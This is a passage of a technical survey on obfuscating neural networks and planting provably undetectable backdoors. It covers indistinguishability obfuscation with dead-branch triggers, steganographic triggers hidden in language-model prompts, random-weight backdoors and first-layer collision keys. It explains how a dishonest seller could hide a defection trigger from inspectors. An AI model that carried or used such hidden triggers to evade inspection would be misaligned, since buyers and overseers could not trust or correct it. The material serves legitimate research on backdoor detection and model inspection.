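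### Approximate copies and shallow networks

Barak and colleagues also consider obfuscated programs that make occasional mistakes, as a neural network trained to imitate another program would. On any given input, the obfuscated program is wrong with a small probability ε, taken over the obfuscator's random choices. These mistakes complicate the proof because the inspector's requests to D depend on the gates of the obfuscated C, so an obfuscator could corrupt the answers to exactly those requests.

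Randomising the encryptions fixes this, because the obfuscator can then no longer predict the requests. Each request concerns two hidden bits and one of sixteen types of gate, so there are 64 possibilities. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most 64ε per request. If ε is small enough, the inspector still succeeds with high probability.

That left open whether obfuscation is possible if the copy only has to be right on most random inputs. Bitansky and Paneth (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, show that it remains impossible in general even if the copy only has to agree with the original on slightly more than half of inputs. Their proof assumes the existence of trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that can be inverted with a secret key. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, they also rule out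 copies that never give a wrong answer but refuse to answer most of the time.

A dishonest seller would have little use for such approximate copies. A copy that agrees with the original on 99 percent of random messages may have lost the trigger, since triggering messages are far rarer than one in a hundred. Barak and colleagues similarly point out that a program that rejects every signature is useless as a replacement for a real signature check, even though the two agree on every input that anyone without the signing key can find.

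Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't help much. Barak and colleagues show that, if factoring certain products of two primes is hard, their counterexample also works for threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, which are essentially shallow networks of perceptrons. No obfuscator then has the virtual black-box property for all neural networks, or even for all those with only a few layers. A class of circuits too weak to contain the counterexample would also be too weak for much of cryptography.

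### Why some clauses can still be hidden

The theorem shows that every obfuscator fails on some programs, but it does not show that an inspector can always read a network. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived". Its secret can be recovered because they designed the program to respond to programs like itself. A dishonest seller can choose what to obfuscate and leave out any such response.

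Obfuscation can work for password checks, which cryptographers call point functions because they output 1 on exactly one input. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) explains why an ordinary one-way function isn't quite enough to hide the password. Such a function may be hard to invert and still reveal the password's first bit, which a virtual black box must not do.

Wee's method uses a permutation π, which scrambles n-bit strings and never gives two of them the same output. Starting from the password x, it computes x, π(x), π(π(x)) and so on, until there are 3n strings. For each string, it picks a random set of positions and records whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The obfuscated program stores the sets of positions and the 3n results (384 for a 128-bit password), and it accepts any input that gives the same results. A particular wrong password matches them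 all with probability 2⁻³ⁿ. There are fewer than 2²ⁿ pairs of passwords, so the chance that some pair gives the same results is below 2⁻ⁿ.

The security proof makes a very strong assumption about π: no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a polynomial number of the 2ⁿ possible strings, which is hardly better than guessing. Wee shows that a similar assumption is necessary, but doesn't argue that this one is reasonable. If an algorithm could solve circuit satisfiability noticeably faster than exhaustive search, an inspector could use it to test whether any password in a large set passes the check. Someone who can only run the program would have to try them one by one. Wee's obfuscator also satisfies a slightly weaker definition, in which the simulator may need more computing power the more closely it has to match the inspector. The impossibility theorem holds for this weaker definition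 too.

A defection clause needs to do more than accept a password. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, obfuscate programs that come much closer to one. Such a program performs a computation f on its input and compares the result with a target y. If they match, it outputs a message z:

output z if f(x) = y, and nothing otherwise.

For example, f might pick out the third word of every paragraph, y might be a long random passphrase, and z might be the instructions for keeping the payment. Wichs and Zirdelis prove that the obfuscated program reveals nothing about f, y or z, as long as y is sufficiently unpredictable even to someone who knows f and z. Their proof relies on the learning-with-errors assumption, which is standard in cryptography. Under this assumption, nobody can efficiently recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations whose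 results contain small random errors.

An inspector who found such a clause beside an otherwise honest model could not tell which part of a message the clause examines, what it looks for or what it would do. Like the encrypted instructions described earlier, the clause hides its trigger and behaviour but not its presence.

The guarantee doesn't cover every trigger. A calendar date is too predictable to serve as y. A signature check doesn't fit the scheme directly because it compares against the result "valid", which isn't secret. Wichs and Zirdelis note that no method can give the same guarantee for every program that almost never produces an output, if the inspector may have additional information about the program.

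### What having the code can reveal

The theorem is relevant to inspection even though its examples are contrived, because it shows that having a program's code can reveal more than any feasible amount of running it. In a stronger version of the proof, Barak and colleagues construct programs whose complete original source code an inspector can recover from any program that computes the same function, even if the obfuscator had unlimited time. Someone who can only run one of these programs cannot efficiently learn even a particular bit of the source.

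If one-way functions exist, the same construction refutes a broader version of the Black-Box Hypothesis, in which the inspector knows in advance that the program belongs to a particular collection. For the collection that Barak and colleagues construct, an inspector who reads the code can easily answer a question that would otherwise be infeasible to answer. The original hypothesis, which allows no such advance knowledge, remains open.

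An AI system that exchanges weights with other systems might have the key it uses to sign its owner's contracts in those weights. Barak and colleagues construct signature schemes that are secure against anyone who only sees signatures, but whose key an inspector can extract from any program that produces the signatures. A general-purpose obfuscator therefore can't guarantee to hide the key for every signature scheme, although this doesn't show that ordinary schemes have the same weakness.

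In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that the problem extends beyond contrived programs, and that most programs of interest probably can't be obfuscated in this sense if the inspector has additional information. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues extended this to all pseudorandom functions in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (2014). A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without that key. Their result assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a weaker form of obfuscation that the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out.

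One impossibility proof uses a bit encrypted so that decrypting it requires a sufficiently small program that computes the function's values on a long list of inputs. Any obfuscated version of the function is such a program. Someone who can run the function but not see its code can collect all the values, but they look random, so no efficient method can compress them into a program that small. A buyer can't use this as an inspection method unless someone prepares the encrypted bit. But the proof shows that an obfuscated program may be safe on its own and still reveal information when combined with other information.

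A dishonest seller therefore can't run a whole model through a general-purpose obfuscator and be sure that the buyer learns nothing from the weights. The seller needs a security proof for the particular kind of program, and the proof has to account for whatever else the buyer might know. Bitansky and colleagues observed in 2014 that such proofs existed only for restricted and mostly simple classes of programs. Proofs for compute-and-compare programs have since extended the range considerably, and it now includes a clause triggered by an unpredictable passphrase.

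## Indistinguishability obfuscation and how it hides a trigger

No obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box, so a dishonest seller has to manage with a weaker guarantee. Barak and colleagues proposed one in the same paper as their impossibility proof. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) preserves what a circuit computes, makes it at most polynomially larger, and makes equivalent circuits look alike. More exactly, if C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then for every efficient inspector A

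|Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1]| is negligible.

For example, one program might compute (x + 1)(x − 1) and another x² − 1. An inspector given an obfuscated version of one cannot tell which formula the programmer wrote.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to iO. The proof uses two programs, one that maps a secret a to a secret b and one that outputs only zeros. These programs compute different functions, so an indistinguishability obfuscator doesn't have to make them look alike. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an iO scheme whose security depends on hardness assumptions that cryptographers had already studied.

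### The best obfuscation possible

The guarantee seems to hide very little. An obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all circuits of a given size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the right function. Equivalent circuits would then have identical obfuscated versions, which satisfies the definition perfectly, even if that version is the most readable form of the program. For a function with only 20 input bits, a complete table of its roughly one million answers would also satisfy the definition, and a buyer could look up the trigger in it.

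Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, showed why iO is nevertheless worth having. They call an obfuscator best-possible if its output reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient algorithm L that tries to learn something from an obfuscated program, there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for any equivalent circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size,

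L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are computationally indistinguishable.

The simulator in the virtual black-box definition could only run the program. Here S receives the code of an equivalent program.

Every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is best-possible. Given C₂, the simulator obfuscates it and runs L on the result. Because O(C₂) is indistinguishable from O(C₁), L's output on one is indistinguishable from its output on the other. Conversely, every best-possible obfuscator is an indistinguishability obfuscator. If L outputs the program it receives, then O(C₁) and O(C₂) are both indistinguishable from S(C₂), and therefore from each other.

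This means the seller doesn't need to know how to hide a trigger. Suppose somebody could, in principle, write the seller's model in a way that conceals its trigger. The seller can add idle gates to the original model until it is as large as the concealed version, then apply iO. The result reveals no more than the concealed version would, even if nobody ever writes that version.

The best possible obfuscation may still be poor. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider simple programs, called ordered decision diagrams, that read each input bit once, from left to right. Each such program has a unique smallest form that a computer can find efficiently, and switching to that form is best-possible obfuscation within this class. But if the program checks a password, anyone can read the password off the path to "accept", and no other diagram for the same check would hide it better.

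Goldwasser and Rothblum also show that efficient iO almost certainly can't work against inspectors with unlimited computing power, even for a simple class of circuits. If it did, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever harder classes of problems built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists think very unlikely. So a backdoor that relies on general-purpose iO is undetectable only to efficient inspectors.

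### A branch that can never run

An honest program and a backdoored one give different outputs on the trigger, so iO doesn't directly make their obfuscated versions look alike. The solution is to compare both with a program that contains the code for defecting but can never run it.

Let H be the honest program and let PRG be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits. For any 256-bit string r, let G_r be the program that

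- keeps the payment and delivers nothing if the message contains a seed s with PRG(s) = r,
- behaves like H otherwise.

If r is truly random, the probability that any seed produces it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If no seed produces r, the defecting branch never runs, so G_r gives the same answer as H to every message. Once H is padded with idle gates to the size of G_r, iO therefore makes O(H) and O(G_r) indistinguishable.

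The dishonest seller instead picks a secret seed s* and sets r = PRG(s*), so a message containing s* activates the branch and triggers the defection. If an inspector could tell this obfuscated program from one with a truly random r, anyone could use that inspector to test whether a given string came from the generator. They would build G_r with the string as r, obfuscate it and give the result to the inspector. All of these steps are efficient, so the test would break the generator.

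If an inspector's advantage is at most ε₁ in telling O(H) from the program with a dead branch, and at most ε₂ in telling that program from the seller's program, where the branch is live, then its advantage in telling O(H) from the seller's program is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Both ε₁ and ε₂ are negligible, so their sum is too.

In the earlier toy example, every honest seller had to include a strange check in their program. With iO, the honest program doesn't need one, because once obfuscated it looks like an obfuscated program with a dead branch. The obfuscation hides the trigger and the theft it sets off, including the fact that they exist.

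Kalavasis and colleagues point out that an NP-hard puzzle couldn't safely replace the generator, because an inspector might still solve the cases a seller is likely to choose.

The dead branch comes from punctured programming, a way of using iO that Amit Sahai and Brent Waters introduced. Christiano and colleagues use iO in a related argument against monitoring a model as it runs.

### From a trained network to an obfuscated one

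Kalavasis and colleagues apply the dead-branch argument to neural networks. Their backdoor also requires a digital signature, so that somebody who sees a triggering input and learns the seed can't make new ones. If w is the content of the input, s the part that may hold a seed, and σ the part that may hold a signature, the backdoored circuit computes

Ĉ(w) if PRG(s) = r and σ is a valid signature of w, and C(w) otherwise,

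where C is the honest circuit and Ĉ the malicious one. If r is outside the generator's range, even a valid signature can't activate Ĉ, so the argument for undetectability stays the same. (The proof in the paper's appendix compares PRG(s) with PRG(r) instead of r. This appears to be a slip, since r already has the length of the generator's output.)

A dishonest firm builds the model in five steps:

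1. It trains a network f in the usual way. The network takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs another number between 0 and 1.
2. It translates f into a Boolean circuit that reads the first k bits of each number.
3. It adds the backdoor. The first k′ bits of each number count as content, and the remaining bits can carry the seed and the signature.
4. It applies iO to the circuit.
5. It translates the obfuscated circuit back into a network.

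An honest firm does the same but skips the third step.

Suppose a loan application contains 100 amounts of up to a million dollars, and the firm uses 20 bits of each as content. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 more bits, so seven extra bits per amount are enough. Activating the backdoor then changes each amount by less than a dollar.

The last step, translating the circuit into a network, is difficult because a network of this kind computes a continuous function, while the bits of a number jump between 0 and 1. The network therefore can't extract the bits correctly for every input. To handle this, it evaluates the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input and outputs the median. At least n + 2 of the copies are far enough from a jump for the network to extract their bits correctly, so the remaining copies can't determine the median.

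The theorem behind this translation assumes the circuit's output changes little between neighbouring inputs. A backdoored circuit violates this assumption at the trigger, where changing a single bit can turn an approval into a rejection. But the backdoor still works after the translation if the firm uses numbers with exactly k bits for the trigger, because all the shifted copies then have the same first k bits. The translation also preserves undetectability, since the firm applies the same efficient translation to both circuits.

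The main theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient iO exist, and that the trained network has a known limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Under these assumptions, any training procedure followed by obfuscation allows a backdoor that is non-replicable and undetectable with white-box access. For any chosen ε > 0, the firm can design the backdoor so that activating it changes each input number by at most ε and brings the output to within ε of a chosen value. Building the model takes polynomial time. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues also works with any training procedure, but it is undetectable only with black-box access.

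The definition of iO requires the honest and backdoored circuits to have the same size, so the honest firm also has to pad its circuit. Otherwise, an inspector could detect the backdoor by counting gates. Kalavasis and colleagues leave this padding out of their description of the honest procedure. A loan classifier needs little padding, because the backdoor needs only the two checks and a fixed answer. If the backdoor contains a complete second language model, the honest circuit may have to be about twice its unpadded size.

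### Triggers for language models

Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed. Kalavasis and colleagues turn to steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. They assume a pair of functions: σ puts a hidden bit string m into a prompt x, and σ⁻¹ recovers it, so that

σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m for every x and m.

Here σ no longer stands for a signature. The backdoored model applies σ⁻¹ to each prompt and tests whether the result is a seed that generates r. If it is, the model responds exactly as a separate, malicious language model would. The undetectability proof is the same as for classifiers.

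Kalavasis and colleagues don't construct the steganographic functions. As an illustration, they suggest that a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled, which a human reader would notice. Their definition doesn't require the altered prompt to look normal or keep its meaning, so a real attack, such as one on a public chatbot, would need a better method.

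A seller who only wants the model to break a deal has an easier task, because the triggering message can look like anything. The seed could go in the order's reference number, where random-looking characters are normal. The language-model version also omits the signature, because it isn't clear how to divide ordinary text into content and signature. Business messages can have a separate field for a signature, so this is less of a problem for them too.

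### Hidden only among unreadable models

The theorem's main weakness is that its reference distribution contains only obfuscated models. The backdoored model looks nothing like an ordinary trained network, so a buyer can refuse it if other sellers send ordinary weights.

Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box undetectable backdoor for arbitrary training procedures is "unlikely". In the extreme case where honest training always produces the same network from the same data, an inspector who has the data can detect any change by repeating the training and comparing the weights.

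Kalavasis and colleagues argue that the theorem is relevant because honest firms have reasons to obfuscate their models. A firm that now keeps its weights secret and answers users' queries on its own computers could release an obfuscated model and let users run it themselves. Competitors couldn't study the architecture or reuse parts of the network for other tasks. They compare this to how Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source code.

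The comparison with Office is weak, because specialists routinely work out what machine code does. The claim that users of an obfuscated model would learn nothing beyond its answers is also too strong for iO. An obfuscated model reveals no more than an equivalent network of the same size, but some programs reveal more than their answers however they are written. Still, a firm might accept that risk if the alternative is publishing readable weights. Honest buyers may be harder to persuade, because they can't easily adapt an obfuscated model or check how it reaches its decisions.

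### Hiding any difference that is hard to find

The dead-branch argument requires a backdoor that the maker can switch off without anyone noticing. A signature check on its own has no obvious dead version, because every ordinary verification key has valid signatures. Barak and colleagues defined a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, that would cover this case. It makes two circuits of the same size look alike whenever no efficient algorithm given both circuits can find an input on which they differ.

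With such an obfuscator, the seller could obfuscate the simple signature backdoor. Finding a message on which the honest and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature, so the obfuscated models would be indistinguishable. More generally, any trigger that is hard to find even with access to both models could be used in an undetectable backdoor, provided that honest sellers used the same obfuscator and padded their models.

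Ordinary iO already achieves this for circuits that differ on only a few inputs, as Boyle, Chung and Pass proved in *On Extractability Obfuscation* (2014). Let H be the honest program and G the one with a hash lock that exactly one 128-bit password opens. Treating passwords as numbers, let M_t, for any number t, be a program of the same size that accepts the password only if the password is below t. M_t is equivalent to G if t is larger than the password, and otherwise it never defects and is equivalent to H.

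Now suppose an inspector could tell O(H) from O(G). Obfuscating M_t several times and giving the results to the inspector would show whether the password is smaller than t. Each comparison halves the range of possible passwords, so 128 would reveal the password. If the lock is secure, then, no efficient inspector can tell O(H) from O(G). The seller can therefore hide even the existence of a single-password lock with iO alone. The same argument doesn't work for a signature check, because it has far too many valid messages.

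There is strong evidence that not every program can be given differing-inputs obfuscation. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption with Auxiliary Input* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) considers two programs. One outputs 1 if it receives a validly signed message and 0 otherwise, while the other always outputs 0. Nobody without the signing key can find an input on which they differ.

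The inspector then receives a program T, which contains the signing key. T takes any program as input, hashes the program's code, signs the hash, runs the program on the signed hash and outputs the resulting bit. If the inspector gives T one of the two obfuscated programs, the output bit shows which one it is.

This objection holds only if T doesn't help the inspector produce signatures, since differing inputs would otherwise be easy to find. Running T doesn't yield a complete signature, because T signs a different hash for each program and reveals only one bit. But the inspector also has T's code, so T must be obfuscated well enough to protect the key inside it, and nobody has proved that this is possible. If it is, differing-inputs obfuscation can't work for all programs when the inspector may have additional information.

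A buyer can't use this to inspect a seller's model, because building T requires the seller's signing key. The objection shows that a general guarantee probably fails, but it doesn't settle whether obfuscation would hide a particular signature backdoor from a buyer who lacks the key.

*New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation* (Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters, 2016) also rules out a strong form of this obfuscation for programs that accept inputs of any length, assuming that some one-way functions resist attackers with considerably more than polynomial time. *Public-Coin Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Its Applications* (Ishai, Pandey and Sahai, 2015) proposes a safer definition, which applies only if inputs on which the two programs differ remain hard to find for someone who knows all the random choices behind the programs. This definition avoids the known counterexamples but doesn't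 help the dishonest seller, whose random choices include the signing key.

### What obfuscation costs

In 2014, Apon, Huang and colleagues described the first working obfuscator with a cryptographic design in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*. The most complex function they obfuscated was a check for a 16-bit password. There are only 65,536 such passwords, so an inspector could try them all.

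Researchers have since found much better constructions, but iO "remains far from practical", according to *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026). Many schemes start from functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn the result of one computation on encrypted data and nothing else. Turning it into iO used to require running the encryption algorithm inside itself once for every input bit. Diamond iO replaces this with matrix multiplications, and Suegami and colleagues estimate this makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

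An obfuscated program would still take an enormous amount of time to run. By the same estimates, the conversion now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of that time. Even if the conversion took only a billionth of a second, running the program once would take more than 3 × 10¹⁶ years, about two million times the age of the universe.

Prototypes run in hours because they handle tiny inputs and leave out parts of the construction. Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has built one based on Diamond iO. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit, which has only 16 possible inputs, can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*.

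Even that file wasn't made with full iO. In his *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), Suegami said that the prototype encrypted a key stored in the program but not the whole circuit. The team hadn't implemented the final step that turns its weaker form of obfuscation into iO, and the prototype's security settings might have been too optimistic.

Longer inputs are the main obstacle. Sora and Enrico explain in *MachinaIO*, the project's proposal, that some of the scheme's parameters must grow in proportion to 2ᴸ for an L-bit input to match the security proof. For 64 bits, that is a factor of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The team plans to use smaller parameters for now, so the proof won't cover the scheme, though it may still be secure. The team belongs to PSE, whose roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. That would hold half of a 128-bit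 seed, while a 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes up about 17,000 bits.

A large model wouldn't have to be obfuscated in full. Most of the computation could run under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. A small obfuscated program would then check a proof that the computation was correct and decrypt only the answer. But Sora and Enrico estimate that suitable proofs would exceed 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits, while their prototype could handle only a few bits of input.

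Homomorphic encryption also requires a lot of computation. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a very small network, with only two matrix multiplications, took about two seconds on encrypted data, 4,000 times as long as the half a millisecond it took on ordinary data. The network's weights weren't encrypted, but hiding a backdoor would require encrypting them as well.

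Unchained reports in *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has called the running times of iO "literally galactic". But he compares iO today to zk-SNARKs, a kind of short cryptographic proof, around 2010. Those have since become practical, and he expects that researchers and AI tools could now reduce the computation iO needs by several orders of magnitude. By the estimates for Diamond iO, an obfuscated language model would still be far from practical after such a reduction, so a seller who wants to hide a backdoor in a usable model today needs a method that doesn't depend on iO.

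## Backdoors that cannot be told from ordinary random weights

Networks start from random numbers, and some ordinary training procedures leave part of those numbers unchanged. An inspector expects these weights to look random, so a seller can hide a secret in them by choosing numbers that pass for random. The seller then has no password check to disguise. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a secret can be hidden this way in two simple kinds of network, even if the inspector has every weight.

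### Reversing every cosine at once

The better-developed of their two results concerns random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Each unit in it has a list of random weights a, one for each input number, and a random shift b between 0 and 1. For an input x, the unit outputs

cos(2π(a·x + b)),

where a·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Training never changes a or b. It only finds the outer weights with which the network adds up the units' outputs, and the classifier then answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total.

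The backdoor key is a list of numbers z for which a·z is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5, in every unit. Adding z to the input moves each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. A unit that gave 0.81 now gives −0.81. Every term in the total changes sign, so the total does too, and the answer flips. This works for any outer weights training finds, as long as the original total was not almost zero.

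The fractional parts of the products a·z vary widely in an honest network but are all close to one half in the backdoored one, so the backdoored weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of z. In every direction at right angles to z, they follow the usual bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows z can see the layers immediately. Finding them without z is a version of the learning-with-errors problem, and an efficient way to find them would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

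The inspector in this proof receives the training data and the random numbers as well as the weights, and could therefore repeat the training run and get exactly the network the seller delivered. The seller followed the prescribed procedure and cheated only in choosing the random numbers, so a proof of correct training does not help unless it also covers where those numbers came from.

The result also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a training method of this kind always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. The backdoored version would have an adversarial example for every input, but no efficient test could tell the two apart, so any efficient test that reliably accepts the robust classifiers would also accept the backdoored ones.

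The key can be sparse, with most of its entries zero. For an input of d numbers, a seller can choose any whole number c and use a key that changes only about d^(1/c) of them. With 10,000 numbers and c = 4, the key would change ten. But the security proof would then rest on a lattice problem in only ten dimensions, which a computer can solve. For the proof to rest on a hard problem, the seller has to change more of the numbers or use a far longer input.

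Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The same key z is added to every input to activate it, so an observer who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find z and then use it on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and undetectable with white-box access.

### A secret direction with more variance

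The other construction uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network again has one hidden layer of random weights. It averages the units' outputs and returns +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

An honest network's weights have the same variance in every direction. The dishonest seller draws them with slightly more variance along a secret sparse direction z. Adding a multiple of z to an input makes the sums entering the units vary more widely. The units replace negative sums with zero and keep positive ones, so a wider spread raises their average output, sometimes past the threshold. The trigger can change −1 to +1, but not the reverse.

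To detect this, an inspector has to notice that some unknown sparse direction has too much variance, which is called sparse PCA (principal component analysis). This is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture says that it is hard to find a group of nodes in a random graph that someone has secretly connected to one another. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof, and its guarantee is weaker than that of the cosine version, because the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible in cryptography.

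### What the key is worth

Neither proof shows that only someone with the key can flip the classifier's answers. An outsider might be able to do so by other means.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If a dishonest bank contractor used this backdoor to sell "profile-cleaning", customers could get better results on their own.

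The ReLU network has a similar weakness. With honest weights, the average output is close to the length of the input divided by √(2π), so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. An input of length 1 gives an average of about 0.40, and adding a change of length 2 at right angles to it raises the average to about 0.89. If the variance along z is twice the normal amount, someone with the key can add the same length along z and raise the average to about 1.20, which is only modestly higher.

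Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the best result any efficient outsider can achieve with the worst result the key holder gets. If the strength is 1 or less, the key is useless, however well the backdoor is hidden.

### An input change that the first layer erases

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a very strong backdoor in deep networks. Someone with the key can produce collisions, which are pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints.

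- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A, whose entries follow the bell curve, and training never changes it. It compresses n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Training can otherwise shape them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

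Random compression is a standard technique because it reduces the size of data points while roughly preserving the distances between them. Some developers also limit how much a network can stretch distances, since this makes it more robust. But this limit rules out many ordinary networks, because it allows no further compression after the first layer, and a classifier with ten possible answers usually has to compress its data again before the end.

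The key is a list z of n numbers, each either 1 or −1, that the matrix almost erases, so that Az is nearly zero. For any input x, the holder computes x + z. Matrix multiplication treats sums term by term, which gives

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

After the first layer, the two inputs are almost identical. The later layers can't increase the remaining difference by much, so the final outputs are almost identical too.

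The seller picks z at random before the matrix exists, then draws a random matrix that maps z almost to zero. Everything after that, including the data and every training step, is the same as in honest training. An outsider has to find a suitable z for a given matrix, which is far harder. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find a whole-number change to the input, of limited size, that shifts all m outputs of the first layer by less than 1/m^ε, for any fixed ε > 0. Changing a single input number by 1 shifts each of these outputs by only about 1, so an outsider can hardly do better.

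### Why the number of solutions matters

Choosing z first changes how likely the seller is to draw each matrix, even though z is random and the matrix is random apart from almost erasing z. Some matrices almost erase more lists than others. If one matrix almost erases twice as many lists as another, twice as many choices of z can lead to it, so the seller is twice as likely to draw it.

Suppose that half of all matrices had 90 solutions and the other half had 110. An honest maker would draw the second kind 50 percent of the time and the dishonest seller 55 percent of the time. The total variation distance between their methods would be 0.05. In general, if N is the number of solutions of an honest random matrix and N̄ its average, the distance is

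½ × the average of |N/N̄ − 1|.

If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the distance would be zero. This is true of some hash functions based on number theory, whose makers can plant a secret without leaving any statistical trace. Neural networks calculate with real numbers and lack that symmetry, so Bogdanov and colleagues have to show that N is rarely far from its average.

They do this by comparing the average of N² with the square of the average of N. N² counts pairs of lists that the same matrix almost erases. The two quantities would be equal if almost erasing one list had no bearing on whether the matrix almost erases another. Most pairs of lists agree in about half of their positions, which makes them nearly independent. Pairs that agree in most positions are dependent, but they are rare. The average of N² therefore exceeds the square of the average of N by a fraction of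 at most about m/n, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes quickly as m grows. The distance is at most about the square root of that fraction.

Each nearly independent pair contributes very little, but there are so many of them that together they account for most of the excess.

Training can't increase the distance afterwards. It treats an honest and a planted matrix in exactly the same way, so the complete models are at least as hard to tell apart as their first layers. The resulting theorem gives a backdoored training procedure for every efficient honest one that meets the three constraints. Ignoring logarithms,

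- the distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n),
- the strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The bound on the distance needs no assumption about computing power, while the bound on strength depends on the lattice assumption.

### Ten thousand inputs and a hundred outputs

If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. A buyer who knows that the seller is equally likely to have delivered an honest or a backdoored model can guess correctly at most about 55 percent of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

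The factor 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Dividing it by √(nm) = 1,000 gives a strength of about 10²⁷ if the later layers preserve distances perfectly. Adding the key to an input changes each of its 10,000 numbers by 1 but shifts each output of the first layer by only about 10⁻²⁸. A random change of the same size would typically shift each output by about 100.

The backdoor's guaranteed strength falls as the network gets deeper. The leaky ReLU, a common type of unit, multiplies negative values by 0.01, so in the worst case each layer shrinks some distances a hundredfold and leaves others unchanged. Ten such layers reduce the guaranteed strength from 10²⁷ to about 10⁷, and fourteen reduce it to below 1. The backdoor may still be strong at that depth, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In wider networks, the guarantee holds for more layers.

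A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible. It shrinks only with the square root of m/n, so with m = 100, the network would need 10¹⁴ inputs to bring it down to one in a million. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly as good as it can be, because a simple test comes close to reaching it. The inspector adds up the squares of all the matrix's entries. For a matrix with a million entries, the sum averages about 1,000,000 if the matrix is ordinary and about 999,900 if it is backdoored, because each of the backdoored matrix's 100 rows has almost no component along z.

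This test is nearly useless on a single model, because the sum typically varies by about 1,400 anyway, and the inspector would guess correctly about 51.4 percent of the time. But small advantages add up over many models. Across 10,000 separately backdoored models, the total would fall short by about a million, seven times its typical variation. An inspector with that many models could be confident that the seller routinely plants backdoors and still not know whether any particular model has one. If the advantage were negligible, no feasible number of models would be enough to detect the practice.

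### Honest models collide too

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find z by exhaustive search but still couldn't reliably detect the backdoor, because honest models also contain such lists.

In the example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. For a random matrix, we can choose a limit so small that a given list has only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of keeping any one output below it. The chance of keeping all 100 outputs below it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so on average one list succeeds. If we double the limit, the average rises to about 2¹⁰⁰. Every such network has a vast number of nearly perfect collisions, but no efficient algorithm can find any of them.

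The seller therefore hides their knowledge of a collision, not the existence of collisions. Even if an inspector somehow found z in the weights, they wouldn't learn whether the seller was honest. An honest seller and a dishonest one differ only in whether they know z, and that knowledge isn't stored in the model. The inspector could catch a dishonest seller by finding a copy of z on the seller's computer or by seeing the seller use it.

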